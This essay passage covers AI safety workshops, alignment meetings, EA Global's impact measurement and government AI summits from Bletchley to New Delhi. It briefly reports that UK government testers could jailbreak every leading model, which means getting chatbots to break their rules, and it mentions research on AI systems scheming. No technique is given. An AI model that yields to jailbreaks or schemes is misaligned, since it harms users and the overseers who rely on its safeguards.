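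The workshops probably sped up the formation of a safety community by a year or two, though they did not create the subject. They also gave that community a respectable venue when it had few. Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student when he helped run the Barcelona workshop and is now a professor at MIT. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. Both would very likely have had good careers without the workshops, but it is less certain that they would have had so many colleagues and students working on safety.

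### Isolation and relabelling

One complaint about safety workshops is that they isolate the subject, because the people who already care about safety gather in one room while everyone else goes elsewhere. Sydney alone will have 48 workshops over two days in December 2026, so someone who attends one on agent safety will miss about two dozen others that day. A paper in the main programme at least has to satisfy referees who may not care about the subject.

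This was a fair description of the risk in 2016, but it doesn't seem to have happened. Alignment papers reached the main programme during the same years, and the workshop organisers wrote several of them. AAAI's separate track is a milder case of the same problem, because its special rubric protects unusual work from unsympathetic reviewers but also lets other reviewers ignore the subject.

The other complaint is that workshops label ordinary research as safety research. At the 2019 ICLR workshop, only five of the 35 accepted papers were about long-term safety or value alignment, and half of the near-term submissions dealt with adversarial inputs. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had also become somewhat more concerned that applicants for safety grants might relabel their existing work. Restating the worries in ordinary terms brought in people who would otherwise have stayed away, but it also meant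 that almost anyone working on reliable software could say they worked on safety. In 2024 a team that included Hendrycks found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with a model's general ability, so a researcher can report progress on safety simply by using a better model.

How much this matters depends on whether the ordinary research was useful. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules, is an adversarial input, as are the altered images that many people worried about superintelligence saw as a distraction. Companies have not solved jailbreaks. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that his team could jailbreak every leading model, though the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some of them, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Davies attributed the gains to engineering effort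 rather than to smarter models. The near-term problem was evidently the right one to study, but it is more doubtful that a decade of papers on altered images helped much with it, and the warning at ICLR about solutions that do not transfer looks sound.

### Meetings beside the conferences

Some organisers wanted to reach the people who attend conferences without having to follow the conferences' rules. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, runs a series called the Alignment Workshop, usually a day or two before a big conference and in the same city. The series aims to help machine learning researchers understand the risks of AGI and find ways to reduce them. Although the events are called workshops, most people come to listen and talk rather than to present a paper.

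About 80 researchers attended the first Alignment Workshop, in San Francisco in February 2023, according to *Past Events*. The second took place in New Orleans that December, just before NeurIPS. Open Philanthropy gave it $166,500, roughly what FLI had expected to spend on its Asilomar conference. Later workshops took place near ICML in Vienna and ICLR in Singapore. More than 300 people attended the San Diego workshop in December 2025, and more than 200 attended the London one in March 2026. The latest was in Seoul on 6 July 2026, alongside ICML. FAR.AI's *Events* lists two policy conferences for 2027 but no further Alignment Workshop.

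People apply through an expression-of-interest form, and the organisers choose among them. One guest at the London workshop, a fellow of a research programme in Cambridge, wrote in *My First AI Safety Workshop* that roughly 15% of the fellows who applied were invited. Guests could book one-to-one meetings on an app, and this guest had three or four a day. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, conversations are off the record by default, but the organisers admit journalists on that condition and post recordings of talks online. This is considerably more open than the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico.

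Because FAR.AI chooses its guests, it can mix people who would not meet at an academic workshop. The speakers in London included two officials from the EU's AI Office, a biosecurity researcher and staff of several AI companies, as well as critics. Christopher Summerfield of Oxford compared research on scheming by AI systems with the ape-language studies of the 1970s and argued that circular methods may mislead researchers. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind complained that many theoretical proposals have little to do with how companies train and deploy models. An open call for papers shows at least roughly whether the wider field cares about safety, which a chosen guest list cannot.

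The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose president is Stuart Russell, held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before the French government's AI summit. Attendance was free but by invitation, and applicants sent a statement of interest or an abstract, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Anyone could watch the livestream. The speakers included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa.

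The IASEAI '25 conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies. In *IASEAI '25* (Center for AI Policy, 2025), an attendee from an American advocacy group said the conference had mainly gathered people already committed to AI safety. A few days later, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the governments' AI Action Summit in Paris.

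The second conference, at UNESCO's building in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026, was much larger. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). It also had more of the features of an academic conference. Researchers from the German AI centre DFKI presented a design that separates an agent's moral rules from its decisions and, with colleagues from Freiburg and Oxford, helped run a workshop on human oversight (DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*).

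### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Unlike FLI at Asilomar, a large conference can reject papers. In 2020 the NeurIPS organisers used this power to require every author to include a statement of the work's broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and its possible consequences for society, good and bad. If the work was very abstract, authors could write that they foresaw no such consequences. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate review by people with expertise in ethics, and the chairs rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year.

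Many researchers disliked the requirement. They argued that someone who proves a theorem about optimisation has no special insight into what people will do with it, and that a forced paragraph of speculation is easy to write badly. Supporters answered that researchers would improve with practice, and that researchers in such an influential field should at least consider how their work might be used.

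The separate statement lasted one year. In 2021 the organisers replaced it with a checklist that included a question about negative effects on society alongside others about code, data and statistics. Authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason. The ethics review continued, so the norm of considering consequences remained, but most authors were expected to give them less thought.

ICML later adopted its own required impact statement. The instructions include a ready-made version for authors with nothing particular to report, which says that the work may have many consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". A great many authors copy it word for word.

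## What does EA Global contribute to AI safety?

EA Global also reaches people who are still deciding what to work on, such as a student choosing a thesis topic or a lawyer thinking of moving into AI policy, whereas machine learning conferences mainly reach people who already do AI research. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA Global, also admits people who work on global poverty, animal welfare, pandemics and other causes, in the hope that they will do more good if they meet each other.

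EA Global grew out of two summits that Leverage Research, a San Francisco Bay Area group, organised in 2013 and 2014. *10 Years of EA Global* (2025), a retrospective by CEA staff, dates the name to August 2015, when the organisers held conferences in California, Oxford and Melbourne. At the California conference, on Google's campus in Mountain View, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and Nate Soares sat on a panel about the risks of AI. All four had attended FLI's private conference in Puerto Rico that January, but the Mountain View audience included people who had come to hear about charity.

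CEA runs EA Global itself and sets a high bar for admission. It also funds and advises local teams that organise regional conferences called EAGx, according to *Upcoming EA conferences in 2024*. The first two EAGx events took place in Boston and Berkeley on 30 April 2016. *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* (2026) counted 67 EAGx events and 18 smaller "EA Summits", with more than 24,500 attendees in 20 countries.

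EA Global attendees book one-to-one conversations through an app, and at the Bay Area conference in February 2024 they averaged 6.7 booked meetings each. The talks matter less. When CEA removed a stage from its Boston conference later that year, it saved about $55,000 on audiovisual services, and only a couple of people complained in the feedback survey about too few sessions (*Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* (2024)).

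### How much of it is about AI?

Nobody seems to have kept a consistent count of AI sessions, so any estimate of the trend has to combine figures that use different categories. *A count of topics at EAG and EAGx's from this year* found roughly three times as many topics on AI and other work on the long-term future as on everything else. One reply listed sessions on other causes and several that fitted neither category, such as a talk by Our World in Data on presenting complex data to the public.

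The balance of causes at the 2023 EAGxCambridge conference looks different depending on how sessions are grouped. Its organisers counted nine sessions on AI, ten on pandemics and other existential risks, four on global health, four on animals, and fifteen on effective altruism itself. AI made up only 21% of the programme, but sessions on catastrophic risks, including AI, outnumbered those on health and animals by 19 to 8. The organisers had wanted a more even balance. One team member had worked in AI safety and concentrated on finding AI speakers, while the person responsible for the other causes had many other jobs. Short of time, they sent invitations from lists that already had a high proportion of AI people.

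The organisers of EA Global in Boston the same year expected about 10% of attendees to focus on global health and development and planned to give the subject about 15% of the content, according to an email quoted in the discussion of *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023). In a 2024 survey of people in effective altruism, 29% chose global poverty and health as their top priority and 31% chose AI risk. The conferences probably focused more on AI and other catastrophic risks than the movement as a whole did.

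CEA went furthest in this direction in February 2024, when it devoted the Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks. In the feedback survey, 37% of respondents rated it more valuable than an ordinary EA Global and 9% less valuable, though some complained that AI had crowded out the other risks. CEA nevertheless dropped the theme for 2025. Robert Harling, who leads the EA Global programme, wrote in *Announcing EA Global 2025* (2024) that one reason was that a large majority of the attendees would have come to an ordinary conference anyway. The other reason was CEA's policy of promoting the movement's general principles above any particular cause, which Robinson (2024) had set out as its new chief executive in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*.

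CEA does not appear to have published a breakdown by cause for 2025 or 2026, but AI was still prominent. The 2025 London conference closed with a session on how effective altruism relates to AI safety, which filled a room with more than 400 people. In May 2026, eight members of an MIT laboratory attended the London conference and met staff of the research group Epoch and the British government's AI safety institute, among others. MIT FutureTech (2026) reports "a lot of excitement" about its work but no specific result.

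CEA also holds a smaller meeting for leaders in the field, the Summit on Existential Security, which grew from 168 people in 2023 to 213 in 2024. Some people want to separate AI safety from effective altruism's general events altogether. One writer in the discussion of *How cause area specific conferences can strengthen the EA* called it "absolutely wild" that no large, recurring conference on existential safety from AI existed. That complaint is weaker now that FAR.AI and Stuart Russell's association both hold regular meetings, but neither holds one open to over a thousand people at all career stages.

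### What the organisers count

The London conference of June 2025 was the largest EA Global up to that point, with 1,596 people. *A reflection on EA Global London* (Harling, 2025) reports a net cost of about $850 per attendee, which is CEA's spending minus what attendees paid. The net cost per attendee was about $1,900 for all of 2023 and $1,300 for all of 2024, so CEA had cut it by more than half in two years, mostly through cheaper venues, less food and higher ticket income.

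The other figure is a recommendation score of 9.07 out of 10, the highest on record at the time. It is the average of attendees' answers when asked how likely they would be to recommend EA Global to a friend or colleague with similar interests. The 523 people who answered were a third of those present, and were probably more enthusiastic than the rest. Even if everyone had answered, the score would measure how much people liked the event, not whether it changed anything.

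CEA had run 24 EA Globals by August 2025. It reports more than 18,000 attendees and 155,000 connections from 2018 up to that date. The attendee total counts many people more than once. In 2024, for example, 2,294 people accounted for 2,870 attendances. The number of different people rose to 2,943 in 2025. CEA estimates connections by multiplying the average number that survey respondents report by the number of attendees, which assumes that people who didn't respond made as many connections as those who did.

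CEA defines a connection as a person the attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour, such as reading a draft. This can include someone the attendee already knew but had not felt able to approach. An "impactful" connection might speed up the attendee's path to doing good, for instance by leading to a job or a collaboration. Both measures depend on attendees' guesses about the future, usually made within days of the event.

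### The price of a connection

The 2024 Bay Area conference is the best one for estimating costs, because it focused on catastrophic risks and CEA published the necessary figures. The event cost about $1,900 per attendee. According to *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* (2024), 820 people came, and the 184 survey respondents reported an average of 9.05 new connections, of which 4.15 were impactful.

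| What counts | Number per attendee | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Every new connection | 9.05 | $210 |
| Every new connection, if both people counted it and each pair counts once | 4.5 | $420 |
| Impactful connections | 4.15 | $458 |
| New connections, if people who skipped the survey made none | 2.03 | $936 |

The last row is surely too pessimistic, but the cost varies more than fourfold across rows that all describe the same conference. A stricter definition of a connection would raise it further. In earlier surveys, CEA asked whether attendees had made an "important professional connection", such as a possible employer, funder or collaborator, and about 80% had, according to a comment on *The best EA Global yet and other updates*. If Bay Area attendees did so at the same rate, and each of those who did made just one such connection, each connection would have cost about $2,400.

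Cost per connection is also a poor guide to which events to hold. Attendees report between seven and ten new connections at almost any in-person event, so the measure nearly always favors the cheapest venue. *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* gives a cost of €387 per attendee and ten connections each, or €39 per connection. Online conferences cost even less per connection. EAGxVirtual in 2022 cost $50 to $80 per attendee, and attendees reported 3.7 connections each, or about $14 to $22 per connection. If all connections were equally valuable, CEA would do best to hold every conference online. It has kept most of them in person, presumably because it expects a conversation with a future employer to be worth far more than a friendly chat over video.

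### Attendees and non-attendees in Australia

Two members of the committee that organised EAGxAustralia 2023, held in Melbourne that September, tried to measure what the conference changed. They asked attendees about their recent behaviour and current attitudes before the conference and again six months later, rather than asking what they had gained from it. They asked non-attendees the same questions, reaching most of them through a mailing list and Facebook groups. They then compared the change among attendees with the change among non-attendees, a method called difference-in-differences.

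Twenty of the questions had numerical answers. Respondents reported how many effective altruism events they had attended in the past six months, how many people in the community they knew well enough to ask a favour, how much they had donated, and how important the movement's principles were to them. They also rated the priority of eight causes, including AI risk, and reported how recently they had done eight things, such as volunteering or applying for a job at an effective altruism organisation.

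| | Attendees | Non-attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first survey | 65 (23%) | 69 (about 5%) |
| Answered both surveys | 38 (14%) | 40 (about 3%) |
| Events in the past six months, at the start | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| People they could ask a favour, at the start | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| Donations in the past six months, at the start | A$839 | A$2,430 |
| Change in donations | +A$43 | −A$1,263 |

Donations were the only measure on which the two groups changed by significantly different amounts, and the researchers did not believe that result. Many Australians give once a year, just before the tax year ends in June. The first survey covered June and the second did not, so a yearly donor would seem to have stopped giving. When the researchers excluded the people they suspected were yearly donors, the gap shrank from A$1,306 to A$341 and was no longer statistically significant. On the other nineteen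 measures, both groups gave nearly the same answers as before. For most measures, the researchers could rule out an effect larger than about 20%.

The study found no significant change in how attendees ranked AI risk, so it provides no evidence that a weekend at a conference like EA Global persuades people to care about AI.

The other concerns connections, because the question about favours is almost the same as CEA's definition of a connection. Attendees at in-person EAGx events in late 2022 reported 7.8 new connections on average. If the Melbourne attendees had made that many and kept them, the number of people they could ask a favour should have risen by about 60%, which would probably have shown up even in a small sample. On the other hand, when CEA asked the 2022 attendees again three to eight months later, they reported about as many new connections as before. But they were recalling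 an event, whereas the Melbourne attendees were counting everyone they knew. Many of the reported connections are probably people an attendee would feel able to email once, with fewer becoming part of a lasting network.

### What the study could have missed

Critics replied that the sample was too small. One calculated that the study had roughly a 23% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a real difference of 0.2 points, which is about what it seems to have found on its attitude and behaviour scales. Reaching 80% power would require about 200 people in each group. A difference of 0.2 might mean that a fifth of attendees moved up one step, for example from having last volunteered within the past six months to having done so within the past month. That would be a worthwhile result for a weekend event.

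The researchers argued that their survey could detect meaningful effects, because it found clear differences between the groups at the start. This argument is weak, because the gap between students and older professionals is probably bigger than any change a conference makes.

Those initial differences also led to a dispute about the method. Difference-in-differences does not require the groups to start at the same level, only that they would have changed in the same way if nobody had attended. That may be false here, because people tend to go to a conference when they are unusually enthusiastic, and enthusiasm tends to fade. If attendees would otherwise have drifted away, then a conference that kept them at the same level had an effect, but the study would record it as zero. One of the researchers accepted that this was the biggest problem with the analysis, but pointed out that a temporary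 boost should have made the six months after the conference look better than the six months before. This reply works only if the boost fades within a year, since many of the attendees may have been to the previous conference too, and the survey did not ask who was there for the first time.

The most important objection for AI safety is that averages hide rare events. CEA's events team said it aims for concrete changes of plan and thinks much of the value comes from a few cases. If one attendee in ten made a major career change, the 38 who answered both surveys would include about four such people. Someone who leaves a software company for an AI safety laboratory also might not read more articles or attend more events than before. The researchers asked an open question about people's plans for improving the world, which could have caught such a move, but they found no interpretable pattern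 in the answers.

CEA's own scoring supports the idea that a few cases account for much of an event's impact, but its scale was so steep that a few were bound to stand out. Staff gave 50 points to an attendee who started a project, 20 to one who got a job, internship or full-time grant, and 1 to one who met somebody inspiring. The top three stories from each event made up between 20% and 55% of its total points.

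The study is reasonable evidence that the conference did not greatly change the average attendee, but very weak evidence about whether it led one or two people into new careers.

### Jobs, grants and a liability bill

CEA looks for those cases by surveying attendees three or four months after each event. In 2024 it collected several that concern AI:

- After the Bay Area conference, an assistant professor of law was working with a state legislator on a bill about liability for harm from AI. The two had met there. The professor had also joined the board of an AI policy think tank after meeting someone who worked for it.
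- Another Bay Area attendee talked to staff of AI safety organisations, applied for several posts, and was eventually offered the job of chief operating officer at a small group that works on building the field. A third met the research manager of an AI safety fellowship and is now a fellow there.
- In London, someone at a European think tank got comments on plans for responding to a consultation on the EU's AI Act from staff of AI companies and of METR and Apollo, which test advanced models.
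- At EAGxAustin, one person heard about a chance to co-found an AI governance project and applied. This person thought it very unlikely that the news would have arrived any other way.

One attendee said that an earlier event in Singapore led to funding for their independent alignment research and gave them the courage to apply to a leading training programme, which accepted them.

These cases are better evidence than a count of connections, because each is an event that an outsider could in principle check. But only 5–10% of attendees answer the follow-up surveys, people with good news have more reason to reply, and CEA chose which stories to publish, so the number of such cases is unknown. It is also hard to know how many would have happened without the conference. The person offered the job of chief operating officer applied because of conversations there, but might have found the vacancy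 some other way.

Surveys taken immediately after EA Global exaggerate its usefulness. One regular attendee admitted to getting excited about projects during the conference, calling it extremely useful on the feedback form, and then never carrying the projects out. A member of CEA's team replied that the follow-up surveys show the same thing, with some plans fading and others going ahead.

People also learn things at the conferences, which counts of connections leave out. Ollie Rodriguez sorted survey answers from about 500 attendees of EAGx and similar events in *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?* (2023). Learning about careers and causes came up more often than connections, even though the survey had specifically asked about connections. Rodriguez still thought organisers should perhaps concentrate on introductions, because people can read about careers online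 but have few other chances to meet.

Broader surveys of the movement avoid some of these problems because they do not draw their respondents from a list of attendees. In the 2022 survey, 26% of respondents said they had made a valuable new personal connection through EA Global, 24% through EAGx and 36% through local groups. EA Global's most likely contribution to AI safety is helping people who already care about the subject find employers, funders and colleagues sooner than they otherwise would.

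### A design that could settle it

The obvious comparison is between people who attended and people CEA accepted who could not come. Both groups wanted to attend and met the same standard, unlike people on a mailing list or rejected applicants. The Australian researchers contacted accepted applicants who had not attended but found too few to analyse. CEA could gather enough by combining all its conferences over several years. Some bias would remain, because people who cancel due to a new job or an illness are likely to have a different year from those who attend.

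Randomisation would remove that bias. The Australian researchers suggested randomly admitting half of about sixty borderline applicants. Sixty people would be too few, though, and the result would apply only to borderline applicants, who may gain more or less than others. Turning away strong applicants at random would be more informative, but it would hurt the conference and the people excluded. Randomising travel grants might avoid this harm. Harling says that CEA has tried to direct these grants to people who could not attend otherwise, and that recipients used about 98% of the support approved for London in 2025. When CEA had more good candidates than money, it could draw lots among similar applicants, and nobody would lose a place that CEA could have paid for.

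The study should measure outcomes that researchers can check for everyone, such as new jobs, grants and joint papers, so that the result does not depend on who answers a survey. CEA already tracks whether people who used its programmes move into certain kinds of job. The study would also have to be large. Suppose that 2% of comparable non-attendees start work in AI safety within a year, and that attending doubles this to 4%. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. EA Global attracts enough people for that over a few years. *Upcoming conferences* lists events in New York in October 2026, San Francisco in March 2027 and London in May 2027.

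## What have government summits and international scientists' dialogues agreed since 2023?

Private organisers ran nearly all the AI meetings described so far and had no authority over their guests. FLI could ask the head of a company to sign a principle but could not require the company to hand over a model for testing. Governments had that power, but until 2023 few showed much interest in using it.

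OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems followed in March 2023, and in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, met the same three executives that month and announced in June that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

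Some people from the private meetings went to work for governments. Paul Christiano, who took part in MIRI's trial workshop in 2012, became head of AI safety at a new American government institute in April 2024. Budgets also grew. Switzerland plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the 2027 summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That is more than forty times FLI's minimum estimate of the cost of its 2017 conference.

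| Summit | Host's main aim | Attendance | Who signed the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Safety of the most advanced AI | About 100 people | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders online, ministers in person | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Investment and adoption | More than 1,000 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
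| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | Spreading AI's benefits | Hundreds of thousands | 86 countries and two organisations at first |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Participation by all countries | – | – |

### Bletchley Park

The British government held the Bletchley Park summit to agree on next steps for "frontier AI", its term for the most capable general-purpose models (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). It capped attendance at about 100 people from some 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis of the later Paris meeting by the think tank CSIS. Britain invited China despite objections from some of its own politicians.

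On the first day of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and that some of the risk came from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This warning was much stronger than the one in FLI's 2015 letter, which referred to "pitfalls".

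The governments promised much less about what they would do. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop policies in their own countries, and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" through existing international bodies. They also promised to meet again in 2024, which was their only promise with a date. They set no limits on what companies could build and required no tests.

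Decisions that Britain announced around the time of the declaration had more lasting results. The government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, where government staff would test advanced models and do research. The United States announced its own institute the same week, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed within about a year.

Britain would probably have had an institute without the summit, since the institute was a renamed AI taskforce that it had set up that spring with £100 million. The summit probably mattered more for the other countries, which had less reason to hurry until Britain invited them to a meeting where it would present its institute.

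The institutes started slowly. At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but three of them had not yet given the British institute access by April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

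Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. But they kept testing models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to those it had made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. A month later, President Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to models before release. The order put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge, and it is unclear whether the centre's testers will take part.

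### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the scientific evidence, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. His team published an interim version for the Seoul summit, the first full report shortly before Paris, and a second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and had full discretion over its content, though 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

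Governments approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports line by line. This is slow and gives each government a chance to weaken a sentence, but it makes the result awkward for them to reject later. By contrast, governments can't block findings in Bengio's report and don't have to accept them. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, while Britain, China and the EU backed it, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a critical newsletter.

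The UN now has its own 40-member panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It presented its first report in July 2026. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, all American allies or partners, agreed to a declaration that set innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024)). China sent officials and scientists to the second day but did not sign (*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy).

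The summit's main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed to by sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024)). Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

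There are eight commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. The first four describe a procedure:

1. Assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
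4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

A company worried about biological weapons, for example, might set its threshold at a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. If tests showed that a new model could do this, the company would have to add safeguards, such as filters on what the model will answer and better protection against theft. If those were not enough, it would have to keep the model off the market or stop developing it.

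The other commitments cover investment, internal accountability, openness and the involvement of outsiders. Companies also promised to publish, before the Paris summit, a safety framework setting out their version of the procedure.

As written, the commitments are much easier to check than the Asilomar principles. But each company chooses its own thresholds, runs or commissions its own tests, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Governments advise on the thresholds only "as appropriate". Bengio welcomed the commitments at the time but said regulation would have to accompany them.

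### How many companies published a framework?

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the model-testing group, shows the position in March 2025, a month after the deadline:

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
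| Published nothing (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) kept the promise, including ten of the original sixteen. Mistral, the leading French developer, missed the deadline, which fell at the Paris summit. The total was unchanged in November 2025, when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) again counted eight of the twenty as having failed, including all three Chinese companies.

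Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, and the drafters of the commitments borrowed from them, so at most nine of the twelve frameworks can be credited to Seoul. The timing suggests that Seoul deserves credit for most of those nine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to Bengio's report, companies announced more than half of the twelve in 2025, and METR's list shows that they did so by March. That many companies probably wouldn't have finished the same kind of document in the same few weeks without a common deadline.

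In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. They allow that this may be natural in a young field, but they found the commitments so vague that outsiders often could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

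California's SB 53 has since made part of the Seoul promise compulsory by requiring a framework from every large developer, whether or not it signed anything in Seoul. Such a law would have been harder to write if no company had produced a framework, though the three earliest frameworks might have been enough of a model.

### Paris and the turn to investment

President Emmanuel Macron wanted the third summit to present AI as an opportunity, and France called it the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, and France announced more than €109 billion of investment. CSIS observes that many companies had met the Seoul deadline, but none of them presented its framework at the summit. They showed off new products instead.

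The final statement covers access to AI, jobs, energy and the environment. The only paragraph on safety commends the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and "notes" the voluntary commitments launched there. The signatories promised a platform for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. American officials reportedly disliked its references to inclusivity, the environment and multilateral cooperation. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A British spokesperson complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not address harder questions of national security.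 *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the defence think tank RUSI, suggests reading Britain's refusal as a defence of what it had started at Bletchley. That reading is generous, since the British government also had reasons to stay close to Washington.

FLI urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits.

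### New Delhi and after

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in the series to be held in the global south. It was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) puts attendance in the hundreds of thousands. India organised the summit's declaration around seven themes, including skills, access to AI, science and trustworthy systems.

This time the United States, Britain and China all signed the summit's declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations as signatories on the last day, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU a few days later. The declaration contains no concrete commitments, which is probably much of the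 reason so many countries signed. Its emphasis on innovation and voluntary safeguards, described in MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026), made it acceptable to the US government.

Leading companies also signed two voluntary commitments, one to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, and one to improve model testing in more languages and cultures (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026)). Both are useful, but neither includes anything comparable to the Seoul thresholds. People discussed such measures at side events, including one where Stuart Russell spoke on international coordination (Digital Watch, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026)).

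Switzerland will host the next summit and has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of it. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti said Switzerland wanted to stress participation by developing countries and closer links between science and rule-making, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

The summits now have more competition from other international efforts. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington in favour of growth through AI. In July, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. China and the United States had begun an official dialogue on AI by May 2026, and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI was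 discussing the next round of talks in October in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

### Was safety pushed aside, or did the agenda widen?

Many people who had welcomed the Bletchley summit believe that governments abandoned the subject just as it became urgent. The summit declarations support this view. In three years, their emphasis shifted from "catastrophic" harm to "trustworthy" AI, while the models became far more capable. Two governments also removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes.

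The other view is that Bletchley was a meeting of countries with advanced AI industries, plus a few guests, and that most of the world had more pressing concerns. For a country with few computers and few engineers, the risk of having no access to AI is easier to see than the risk of losing control of it. The UN dialogue provides some evidence for this. Its organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first. Most other groups put safety first.

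Paris is a weaker example of widening participation than New Delhi or the UN, even though 36 of the 58 countries on the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) had not been at Bletchley. Of those 36, 21 were members of the EU, which had itself signed at Bletchley, and only four were African: Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa.

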